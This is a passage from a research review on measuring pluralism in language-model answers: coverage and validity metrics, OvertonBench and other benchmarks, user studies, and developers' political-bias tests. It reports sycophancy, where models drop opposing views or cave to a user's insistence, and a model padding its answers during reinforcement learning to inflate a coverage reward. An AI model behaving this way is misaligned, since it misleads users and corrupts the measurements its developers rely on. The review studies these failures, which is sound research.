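coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose residents hold five views on car-free streets. An answer that presents four views, three of which residents hold, has a coverage of 0.60 and a validity of 0.75. A developer who looks only at coverage can raise it by making the model write more. If the model lists 25 views, including all five that residents hold, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.20, and the reader can't tell which 20 views no resident holds.

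Both fractions depend on how the evaluator counts. If an answer makes one supported point in three different wordings and adds one unsupported point, its validity is 0.50, but an evaluator who counts each wording separately will get 0.75. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evaluators to merge paraphrases. It's harder to decide whether "close streets for safety" and "close streets so that children can walk to school" are one view or two. The list of supported views may also be incomplete, and then a sensible point that no survey respondent made will lower an answer's validity.

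### Checking answers against a list of values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggested using existing datasets of human values to test for Overton pluralism, and *Modular Pluralism* (2024) did so. In its system, several small models, each trained on texts from a particular community, comment on a question, and a larger model summarises their comments in one answer. Software then checks whether the answer entails each value that the Value Kaleidoscope dataset lists for the situation. By this measure, the system improved coverage by up to 50.3 percent. VITAL, Shetty and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for healthcare questions, uses the same kind of check.

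Both projects also used pairwise comparisons, in which people or GPT-4 picked the more pluralistic of two answers. The *Modular Pluralism* system's win rate was 16.5 percent higher than the strongest alternative's when people judged, and 45.8 percent higher when GPT-4 did. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have greatly overestimated how much people preferred the system.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that neither method establishes the range of views people hold. A language model wrote the values in Value Kaleidoscope and people then reviewed them, so a view the model omitted can't affect the score. A pairwise win shows only that one answer seemed better to the judge than another. An answer with two of six views can beat an answer with one, and the judge may not know that the other four exist.

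### Asking the people who hold each view

OvertonBench, the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built instead, asks people whether an answer represents their own view. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and came from an earlier study called Model Slant. The other 45 came from a dataset called PRISM and covered everyday values, such as whether families should always stick together. Each participant received three questions and did the following for each:

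1. They wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented their perspective.
3. They marked at least ten other participants' opinions "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

This gave about 60 participants per question. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, using the number of groups that gave the clearest separation. Each group counts as one viewpoint. The groups reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85 percent of the opinions they saw from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. But the groups are not sharply separated, averaging 0.38 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

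An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

For example, one question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and participants fell into six groups by viewpoint. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the views of two groups, the about 61 percent of participants who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence and the about 5 percent who accepted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. Its unweighted score is 2/6, or 0.33, and its score weighted by group size is about 0.66. None of the other seven models covered any of the six viewpoints.

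The table gives the scores for all 60 questions, after a statistical adjustment for how difficult each question was.

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |

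On the unweighted score, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average, so the order of the other seven models means little. The more informative result is that these models, which were current in early 2025, typically left out about six in ten viewpoints.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare the scores with three reference points. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give an unweighted score of 0.17, which every model beat. Covering only the *largest* viewpoint would give a score of 0.52 when weighted by headcount, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the unweighted score is 0.687. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were therefore missing from all eight answers, according to the people who held them.

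### How much weight the scores can bear

Some of these viewpoints belong to only one person each. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 groups among 61 participants, and the published scores imply that at least 11 had only one member. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups with 50 members in total, and o4-mini covered five with 53. Their unweighted scores were 0.15 and 0.38, so satisfying three more people more than doubled the score. A lone dissenter may well have a reasonable view, but one careless rating can change the unweighted score as much as the judgment of a group of 40.

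The rule for covering a viewpoint also makes it easier for small groups to pass by chance. Suppose that, whatever their view, 60 percent of people rate an answer 5 and the rest rate it 2, for an average of 3.8. A group of one will reach the required average of 4 about 60 percent of the time, but a group of 40 will reach it only about 21 percent of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which is partly why models often failed to cover the majority's view. The paper's formal definition would be easier for large groups to meet, because it requires only that most holders of a view feel represented. If seven of ten people rate an answer 4 and three rate it 2, the answer meets that definition but fails the rule because its average is 3.4.

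Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether the cutoff of 4 affects the rankings by trying lower cutoffs, down to 3.6. The top three models stayed the same. The typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order. The researchers call the rankings robust, which seems too strong for the models below the top three.

The topic made a larger difference. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest unweighted score (0.36) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.22). Poole-Dayan and colleagues had also found o4-mini to be the best model in a smaller version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions. On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest score (0.49) and o4-mini the second lowest (0.40). A developer who wants a pluralistic chatbot for parenting advice would therefore learn little from a ranking based on questions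 about tariffs.

It is also unclear what participants meant when they said an answer represented them. A committed supporter of gun control might give a balanced answer a 3 because half of it argues for the other side, even if it states their view accurately. If many people rate answers this way, a low score doesn't prove that the rater's view was missing, and no single answer could satisfy all six groups on gun control. Poole-Dayan and colleagues plan to study how hedging and length affect these ratings.

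The OvertonScore measures only coverage, so adding views that nobody holds doesn't directly lower it. It also treats the United States as one population, which is typical of the field. In a review of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found four papers that tested Overton pluralism against real people's views, and none did so separately by country or demographic group.

### An AI judge in place of participants

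Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings. For each prediction, they gave Gemini the participant's written opinion and examples of how that person had rated other models' answers to the same question. On the political questions, its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale.

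A much simpler method, which averages the person's ratings for the other seven answers and rounds the result, did almost as well. Its error was 0.70, without using the text of the new answer. Most of Gemini's accuracy could therefore come from detecting whether a participant tends to give high or low ratings. That is of little use for comparing models, because the same people rate all of them.

The paper's main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. To calculate it, Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions and recomputed the scores. They repeated this for each of the eight models and averaged the correlations. A high correlation is easy to achieve this way because the other seven models in each ranking kept their human ratings. The paper also lists the score that Gemini's predictions give each model, and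 ranking the models by these scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the difference. It ranked seventh in the human scores and first in Gemini's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are also close together, so even a good judge would get some of the order wrong. Still, a developer who used Gemini to choose the most pluralistic of the eight models would have picked one of the least pluralistic.

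This limits what the judge can show about newer models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used it to score three of them on the political questions. Grok-4 received 0.35, GPT-5.1 received 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro received 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models. The judge had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, so the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's low score gives no sign that the judge favours models from its own family. The researchers' website for the benchmark reports only the eight original models.

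### Whether pluralistic answers look slanted

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between pluralism and political neutrality, which developers often aim for. They compared their results with those of the Model Slant study, in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had people compare pairs of answers and judge their political slant. For the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies share, more neutral models tended to have lower OvertonScores, with a correlation of −0.41.

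Seven models are too few to show this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. One model, o4-mini, may also have a large influence on the result, because it was the most pluralistic on these questions and the second most slanted in the Model Slant study.

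The two goals are still different in principle. The answer "Gun policy requires balancing safety and freedom" favours neither party, but it doesn't state the view of any of the six groups. An answer that presented all six views fairly could look slanted if four of them were closer to one party's position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that Llama 3.3 scored higher than Llama 4, although Meta had worked to reduce political bias in the newer model. The unweighted difference was less than 0.03 on both sets of questions, so this is weak evidence that reducing bias made the model less pluralistic.

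### Collecting viewpoints from online discussions

PluralEval takes its viewpoints from existing Reddit discussions. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 threads from communities on economics, politics and personal disputes. Language models split the comments into single opinions, grouped similar ones and summarized each group. A model then judged which summaries a chatbot's answer expressed. This lets researchers calculate both coverage and validity without recruiting participants for every test.

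The most important finding is that models covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and coverage of opposing views fell the most. This reflects sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A benchmark that uses only neutral questions will therefore overestimate the range of views seen by users with firm opinions, who would probably learn the most from the other side.

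Revealing a user's belief also made GPT-4.1 worse at estimating what other people think. In a test that Mundada and colleagues added for their peer reviewers, the model had to pick which of two opinions about a personal dispute had more votes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 percent when the prompt included a user's belief.

The reviewers recommended the paper but raised several objections:

- **Human perception.** Nobody had shown that answers with higher PluralEval scores seem more pluralistic to people. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person could judge coverage only if they knew all the crowd's viewpoints. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking participants only about their own view.
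- **Matching.** The scores depend on a model's decision that an answer expresses an opinion. In a check of 100 decisions, half of them matches, it agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most of its mistakes were lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that differed slightly from the one in the answer.
- **Several answers.** The coverage test combines the viewpoints from several answers to the same question, but a user normally reads one.
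- **Population.** Reddit's users are disproportionately male and don't represent the public. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe the results as specific to the platform.

They also argued that comparisons between models remain valid under lenient matching because it affects all of them, but this holds only if it affects them equally. A lenient judge has more chances to find a match in a long, vague answer than in a short, precise one, because the long answer touches on more topics.

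PERSPECTRA, another benchmark, tests whether models can tell viewpoints apart. Models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misclassified concessive structures, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting it. An AI judge with these weaknesses could give an answer credit for representing a view that the answer mentions only to dismiss.

Training for pluralism may reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents PlurPO, a form of preference training that draws on diverse candidate answers. One test presents the same personal dispute from each side. A model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is speaking. Of the methods compared, PlurPO led to this least often. It was about as likely to blame both narrators, so it hadn't simply made the model harsher. However, the test measures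 only verdicts, and a model can stop flattering users without describing more views.

### Whole perspectives and single arguments

An answer may cover each argument separately but miss the views of people who combine them, such as a resident who wants car-free streets for cleaner air but worries about deliveries. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured coverage of individual points and combinations of points separately, using reviews of 100 books. They grouped similar sentences into "aspects", such as a complaint about the ending, and grouped reviews with similar combinations of aspects into five "perspectives" per book. They then checked how many of the aspects and how many of the perspectives appeared in 100 reviews by a model.

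When Gemini 2.5 wrote each review as a different invented person, its reviews covered 98 percent of the aspects but only 34 percent of the perspectives. No model in any set-up covered more than 52 percent of the perspectives, while a separate set of human reviews covered 98 percent. A model can therefore make nearly every point that readers make without combining the points as readers do.

These percentages describe a hundred short reviews, so they don't show what one answer would contain. The choice of five perspectives is also somewhat arbitrary. Because the method counts sentences on each aspect, some of the human variety may come from people writing reviews of very different lengths. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses, which avoids having to define categories. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures how prominent each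 topic is, because a model can mention every topic and still give some much less attention than people do.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage and validity to a more technical task, commenting on proposed US federal regulations. Agencies must invite public comments on these proposals, and the researchers gathered 42.3 million of them and built a benchmark from 558 proposals. Models wrote comments on each proposal, and an AI judge compared the claims in them with about 43,000 claims by real commenters. In some runs, a model wrote as seven kinds of commenter in turn, such as a labour union or an industry group, and the researchers pooled the results.

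| Model | Validity, plain prompt | Validity, seven personas | Coverage, plain prompt | Coverage, seven personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 21% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 20% | 38% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 33% | 33% | 46% |

Personas raise coverage, but Spangher and colleagues explain that, except for Llama 3.3, the gain comes mostly from writing three to six times as many claims. Suppose GPT-5 makes 100 claims with the plain prompt, of which 18 match a real comment. If it makes 400 with personas, about 81 match and 319 don't. An official would have to read nearly four times as many unmatched claims, even though validity rises slightly, from 18% to about 20%. Padding therefore doesn't necessarily lower validity, since the added claims may match real comments as often as the original ones. Evaluators could detect padding by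 also reporting the number of claims or by comparing answers of the same length.

More than half of the models' claims made a new point on a topic that commenters had raised, and some of these points may have been useful even without a match. Low validity is a problem if an agency wants to know what the public thinks, but it might be welcome if the agency wants fresh criticism.

The benchmark also shows which groups the models agree with most often. When GPT-4o mini addressed the same point as a real commenter, it agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with labour unions 38 percent of the time. GPT-5's rates varied less between groups, with 68 percent for industry, its highest figure, and 61 percent for unions. According to Spangher and colleagues, human commenters also agree with unions less than with other groups, but the models agree with unions even less than humans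 do.

The models were also milder than the public. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of human claims, and it rarely argued from personal experience. A coverage score based only on whether an answer mentions a union's safety concern would not distinguish a request for a small change from a rejection of the rule.

### Whether post-training removes views or combines them

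When post-training makes a model's answers more alike, the model may be dropping viewpoints, or it may be including several in each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 before and after post-training. The study sampled five answers to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions and used GPT-4 to classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

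Before post-training, most answers took one side. Afterwards, many more presented both sides, the five answers agreed with one another more often, and the average length rose from 37 to 412 words. Lake and colleagues also looked for information that was missing after post-training. When the original model's answer contained something that the post-trained model's answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the original answer as unhelpful.

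This offers another interpretation of the loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured. Balanced answers are more alike than a mix of answers for and against, so a shift toward balance would appear as a loss in their measure. But such a shift can't explain the contradictory answers they found on contested value questions.

Lake and colleagues' evidence has important limits. They used GPT-4 to judge what was helpful, so their evaluation would not count the loss of a minority's argument if GPT-4 undervalued it. They also used yes-or-no questions, which have only two sides to present. OvertonBench found an average of about seven viewpoints on everyday questions and nearly ten on political ones, so an answer that explains "both sides" may omit most of them. The two findings are compatible because post-training can make single answers more balanced and still leave them far from covering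 the range of views. Llama 2 is also an old model, and later post-training methods may have different effects.

### Training a model for coverage

Developers can also use measures of coverage to train models. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small open models with a reward based mainly on the share of reference viewpoints each answer contained. Smaller parts of the reward depended on how many of the answer's viewpoints were distinct and on whether the answer followed a set format.

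They first had to make the measurement harder to game. Their software compared sentences by similarity of meaning, so several sentences in an answer could match the same reference viewpoint, or one sentence could seem close to several viewpoints. They therefore accepted a match only if the sentence and the viewpoint were each other's best match, and then removed both from further matching. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the trained model scored 54.6 with this rule and 39.4 without it.

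Fu and colleagues also found that, without the reward for distinct viewpoints, answers kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps, which they interpret as the model padding its answers to increase coverage. With the reward, length levelled off and coverage was no worse. However, giving distinctness the same weight as coverage reduced the score from 54.6 to 43.7. The reward discourages repetition but still doesn't measure validity, so it penalizes the model little or not at all for including a distinct viewpoint that nobody holds.

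On the researchers' own test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 after this training, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when explicitly asked for multiple perspectives. The trained model had an advantage because its training data and the test came from the same source. A language model wrote most of the reference viewpoints in that source, and people reviewed them. The test therefore partly measures how well a model has learned which viewpoints this dataset tends to include.

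An adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, is a better test of whether the training generalises. The trained small model scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 when Fu and colleagues only prompted it to give several perspectives, so the training did help on questions from another source. However, the small model no longer led the much larger GPT-5.4, which was slightly ahead at 0.441.

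## Presenting several viewpoints to a user

An answer can include every viewpoint and still leave its reader confused about what people think. Under expression (D7), the last of the seven desiderata, a model should convey disagreement without harming the user's experience. Khurana and colleagues compare this task to explaining an AI system's decision, where the quality of an explanation depends on who reads it. They leave open whether users would rather expand their worldview or hear from people in similar cultures, and whether what users want is always what they need. None of the 64 papers they reviewed tests D7, so evaluators first have to decide what to measure.

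### What a reader should gain

Suppose a forum moderator asks a chatbot whether "I hate boomers" is offensive. A survey has found that 60 percent of the forum's members consider it rude but not hateful, 30 percent hateful, and 10 percent harmless.

Researchers have to test people who have read an answer to find out whether it conveys how a group's views are split. To check whether readers understand each view, researchers could ask them to restate it, then ask people who hold that view whether the restatement is fair. To check whether readers know how common each view is, researchers could ask them how many of 100 members hold it and compute the total variation distance between these estimates and the survey results. Both tests need a comparison group that saw no answer, because some people would guess well anyway.

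Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure because readers can rate them, but high ratings aren't always a good sign. Readers should trust an accurate answer more than an inaccurate one, so a study of trust should include some answers with deliberate mistakes. Readers may also be satisfied only because an answer repeated their own opinion.

The moderator also has to decide whether to remove the post. Researchers could record how long the decision takes and whether the moderator changes it after seeing the full survey. If a longer answer slows people down without improving their understanding or their decisions, it is probably overloading them.

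Users want different kinds of help even within one topic. Most people who asked the chatbot Claude about the 2026 US elections wanted information, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Those asking about lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to want help deciding. A list of views may be enough for users who want information but not for those who want help deciding.

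### Five ways to phrase the same disagreement

The chatbot could answer the moderator in several forms:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Are you applying the forum's rules or asking how members would react?" | The user learns nothing yet about the disagreement |
| List of views | "Members could see it as rude, hateful or harmless." | It gives no frequencies |
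| Summary with quantifiers | "Most members find it rude, some find it hateful and some find it harmless." | Readers may interpret the words differently |
| Percentages | "About 60 percent find it rude, 30 percent hateful and 10 percent harmless." | The numbers look precise even if the model is guessing |
| One view with a note of dissent | "It's rude but not hateful, though some members disagree." | It hides what the dissenters think |

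These weaknesses follow from the wording alone. To find out which form works best, researchers would have to give each reader one of the five forms at random and measure all the outcomes above.

The summary with quantifiers is true but vague. "Most" can mean any share from just over half to nearly everyone, and "some" describes both 30 percent and 10 percent. A reader who takes "most" to mean 80 percent and divides the rest evenly will believe the split is 80–10–10. That reader will assign 20 percent of the members to the wrong view and think the view that the post is hateful is a third as common as it is. Changing the second "some" to "a few" would show which minority is larger, but not by how much.

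Quantifiers such as "most" can also mislead, depending on which judgment is counted. "Most members don't find it hateful" describes 70 percent of members, and "most members find it at least rude" describes 90 percent. A moderator might leave the post up after reading only the first statement but remove it after reading only the second.

Khurana and colleagues want quantifiers to match the share of people who hold each view. To do this, a developer has to know how readers interpret the words, not just what they logically allow. The developer could show people several summaries, ask them to estimate the shares, and choose the wording that produces the most accurate and consistent estimates.

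Percentages avoid the vagueness, but tests by Meister and colleagues showed that a model's estimates can be far from the real shares. A chatbot that gives percentages should therefore state whether they come from a survey and who was surveyed.

Adding "some members disagree" is the shortest way to give a verdict without implying that everyone agrees. In this case, though, the phrase covers both the 30 percent who think the post is worse than rude and the 10 percent who think it is fine.

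Clarifying questions work best for ambiguous input, but asking one could help here too. The moderator may have rules to apply, in which case they don't need a survey of opinion.

A summary can also blend the views into a compromise that nobody holds. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) compared four older chatbots with 335 people on conflicts between values. The chatbots scored higher than people on "both/and" reasoning but lower on willingness to preserve difference on some morally charged issues, such as capital punishment. The study measured the chatbots' own responses, so it doesn't show how those responses affect readers.

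### What user studies have found

Recent user studies show more clearly how readers perceive answers than what they learn from them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that was balanced, agreed with them or opposed them. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The chatbot's stance had weaker effects on how participants rated the quality of communication.

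Users therefore didn't trust the chatbot less for being balanced, but they may not have trusted it more either. The published percentages imply that only 19 people used the balanced chatbot and 17 the agreeing one, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.32. The participants' comments also suggest that people who hear only their own side may not notice that anything is missing, which is a reason not to rely on their impressions. Thirteen of the 17 people with the agreeing chatbot described its answers as comprehensive and informative, compared with 12 of the 19 with the balanced one.

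According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the Model Slant study found that users rated answers as less biased and of higher quality when a prompt told the model to be neutral. One model's original answer on the death penalty gave only arguments for abolition. Its neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and included the statement that "states remain divided". This improves coverage, but it doesn't tell the reader how many people hold each view.

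*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes interviews with people who tried a chatbot that gives voting advice. Most thought it compared the political parties in a balanced way. Few questioned whether its claims were true, although most knew that such chatbots have limitations. They seem to have trusted it partly because its answers were detailed, though detail is a poor guide to accuracy.

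The interviews also show why letting users ask for more views won't work for everyone. One participant pointed out that people need to know what to ask, which is hard if they know little about the subject. Another, who had already researched the election, felt "rather overwhelmed" by the chatbot's repeated invitations to discuss it.

Designers have also suggested chatbots with several personas, each presenting a different perspective. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for such systems, acknowledges that experiments have not yet confirmed the hoped-for benefit.

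### Developers' tests of political balance

AI companies have their own tests of how models present opposing political views. Anthropic, which develops Claude, asks a model for help with the same topic from two opposing sides. The version in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three criteria:

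- whether the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness
- whether they acknowledge opposing views
- whether the model refuses to help

Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its responses. Two equally one-sided essays can pass the main test, but each user reads only one of them. A one-sided essay is reasonable if the user asked for a persuasive one, but the main score doesn't show whether someone who asks an open question would learn about opposing views.

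Scores for even-handedness have since approached the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three newer Claude models had reached 99 percent by October 2026. The audit found no published information on the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. The test can now do little to distinguish between models with scores this high.

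Two AI graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85 percent of the time. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics each phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. On a scale where 0 is unbiased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 models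 scored about 30 percent lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most biased answers.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most conversations aren't political. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated in October) refers to the same test and gives no newer scores.

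Both tests place opinions on a line between two political sides, mostly in the American context, so they aren't designed to check for views that fit neither side. Anthropic's test covers only single answers, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that use web search. Anthropic added a multi-turn test for Claude Opus 5, but it is about election integrity. Neither company's political bias test measures what people understand or believe after reading an answer.

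Outside tests show how much the results depend on the format. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* describes a Washington Post test that asked six chatbots political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, so the limit didn't make one-sided answers unavoidable. The Decoder adds that sorting answers into "left" and "right" may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

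GPT looked much more balanced in a Swedish study. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and analysed about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral texts. The two tests differ in country, length and scoring, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast. A developer still can't assume that a model balanced in long texts will be balanced in a two-sentence answer.

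### Judging the whole conversation

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that they support car-free streets, and another says they oppose them. If the chatbot agrees with both, its answers together contain both views, but neither user has encountered the other side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that evaluators should therefore look at how a model handles disagreement within a conversation. PluralEval found that coverage falls when a prompt reveals the user's belief, which supports this concern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests that tests without earlier context may understate the problem.

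Vishwarupe and colleagues look for three behaviours after a user pushes back. In scoping, the model makes clear that a view is one of several. In signalling, it names the opposing view or evidence. In repair, it changes its position only for a good reason. They score each answer to a pushy message as

scoping × signalling × repair

and average the results. The first two are 0 or 1. Repair is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if its motives seem mixed, and 0 if it just gives in. In their example, a model first warns a user against putting an emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The user replies that it is being too cautious, and the model endorses the plan, which earns a score of 0.

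One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, finance and relationships. In the second message, the user always insisted on their claim without giving a new reason. The model moved towards the user 73 percent of the time. Independent annotators judged 18 percent of its changes of position to be principled and 49 percent to be capitulation. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user 81 percent of the time. The models held firm most often when facts could settle the question.

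The average scores, 0.21 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.14 for GPT-4o, are harder to accept. Because the formula multiplies its parts, an answer without scoping scores 0. Only 11.6 percent of Sonnet 4.5's second answers included scoping, so its average shouldn't exceed 0.116 unless the researchers excluded many conversations. The share of principled changes is also more likely to be too low than too high, because annotators had to choose "capitulation" when they were unsure, yet the researchers describe it as an upper bound.

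The experiment also tests sycophancy more directly than pluralism. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user could have improved the answer. The cryptocurrency example has a fairly clear best answer, unlike a dispute about values. Because no user offered a good argument, the study can't show whether models respond better to reasons than to insistence. A model that never changed its position could get a perfect score if it kept acknowledging and explaining the other side.

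A better test would continue the same conversation in three ways: the user insists, offers a good new argument, or neutrally asks for more detail. A good model would change its position mainly in response to the new argument. Evaluators could also record which views the user has encountered after several turns. A chatbot that begins with a short summary and adds detail on request may do poorly on a test of single answers but cover many views by the end of the conversation.

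The case for judging conversations is strongest against distributional pluralism, because a model can produce the right mix of views across users while giving each user a one-sided answer. The case is weaker against Overton pluralism, because a single answer that sets out all the reasonable views gives every user more than one. But even that answer succeeds only partly if the model abandons the other views as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their score should supplement rather than replace tests of coverage.

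Someone must also decide what counts as a good reason for a model to change its position. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting scores under different standards, such as one that accepts only peer-reviewed evidence and another that also accepts lived experience. If a chatbot changed its judgment of a reclaimed slur after a user described growing up with the word, the change would count as giving in under the first standard and as learning something under the second.

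## What published evaluations test and what they omit

Khurana and colleagues found no paper that tests how a model presents disagreement to its users. The strength of this finding depends on which papers they read and what they counted as a test.

### How the review worked

Khurana and colleagues started from a few key papers and followed citations to others (snowballing). They also searched for work on language models that mentions subjectivity, disagreement or perspectivism, and for "persona prompting" (telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person). They excluded personalization, which adapts a model to one user's preferences. They set no limit on publication date but prioritized recent work, and they accepted some preprints.

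One author coded each paper, recording the kinds of metric it used, whose judgments the model was supposed to match, and which of the seven desiderata it evaluated. A desideratum counted only if the paper explicitly stated it as an aim. A paper that measures the distance between a model's distribution and the human one in effect checks calibration (D5), but it received no mark for D5 unless calibration was a stated aim.

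Two pairs of authors compared their decisions on shared papers to keep the coding consistent, six papers for one pair and eight for the other. Khurana and colleagues describe this as roughly 10 percent of the 64 papers. That is about right for each pair separately, but if the two sets don't overlap, together they make up 22 percent. They don't report how often the coders agreed, and they acknowledge that coding by a single person may introduce some subjectivity.

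### What the papers cover

The review's main text refers to 64 papers, but its appendix table of these papers has 63 rows. The counts below come from the table, and one paper can count towards several desiderata.

| Desideratum | Papers | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| D4 Predict judgments | 57 | 90% |
| D6 Represent all perspectives | 14 | 22% |
| D1 Recognise when input is subjective | 7 | 11% |
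| D3 Recognise why | 6 | 10% |
| D5 Calibrate to frequencies | 5 | 8% |
| D2 Recognise which type | 3 | 5% |
| D7 Express subjectivity to users | 0 | 0% |

More than half of the papers (33) are marked only for prediction. Three papers cover three desiderata, and none covers more. No paper is marked for both calibration and representation, so none set out to test whether a model that matches the overall shares of opinion also serves minorities well.

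Distance measures such as total variation appear in 31 rows, F1 in 30 and accuracy in 26. Another 17 rows list reliability measures, such as the correlation between a model's ratings and people's. Accuracy and F1 are reasonable choices when a model predicts one person's label, because that person gave only one answer, but they are much less informative about how answers vary across a population.

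Evaluations most often compare models with individual annotators (27 papers), while 20 papers compare them with particular groups and 18 with the full distribution of human judgments. This fits Khurana and colleagues' observation that researchers have focused on steering models towards one perspective rather than capturing the whole range.

### The gaps Khurana and colleagues identify

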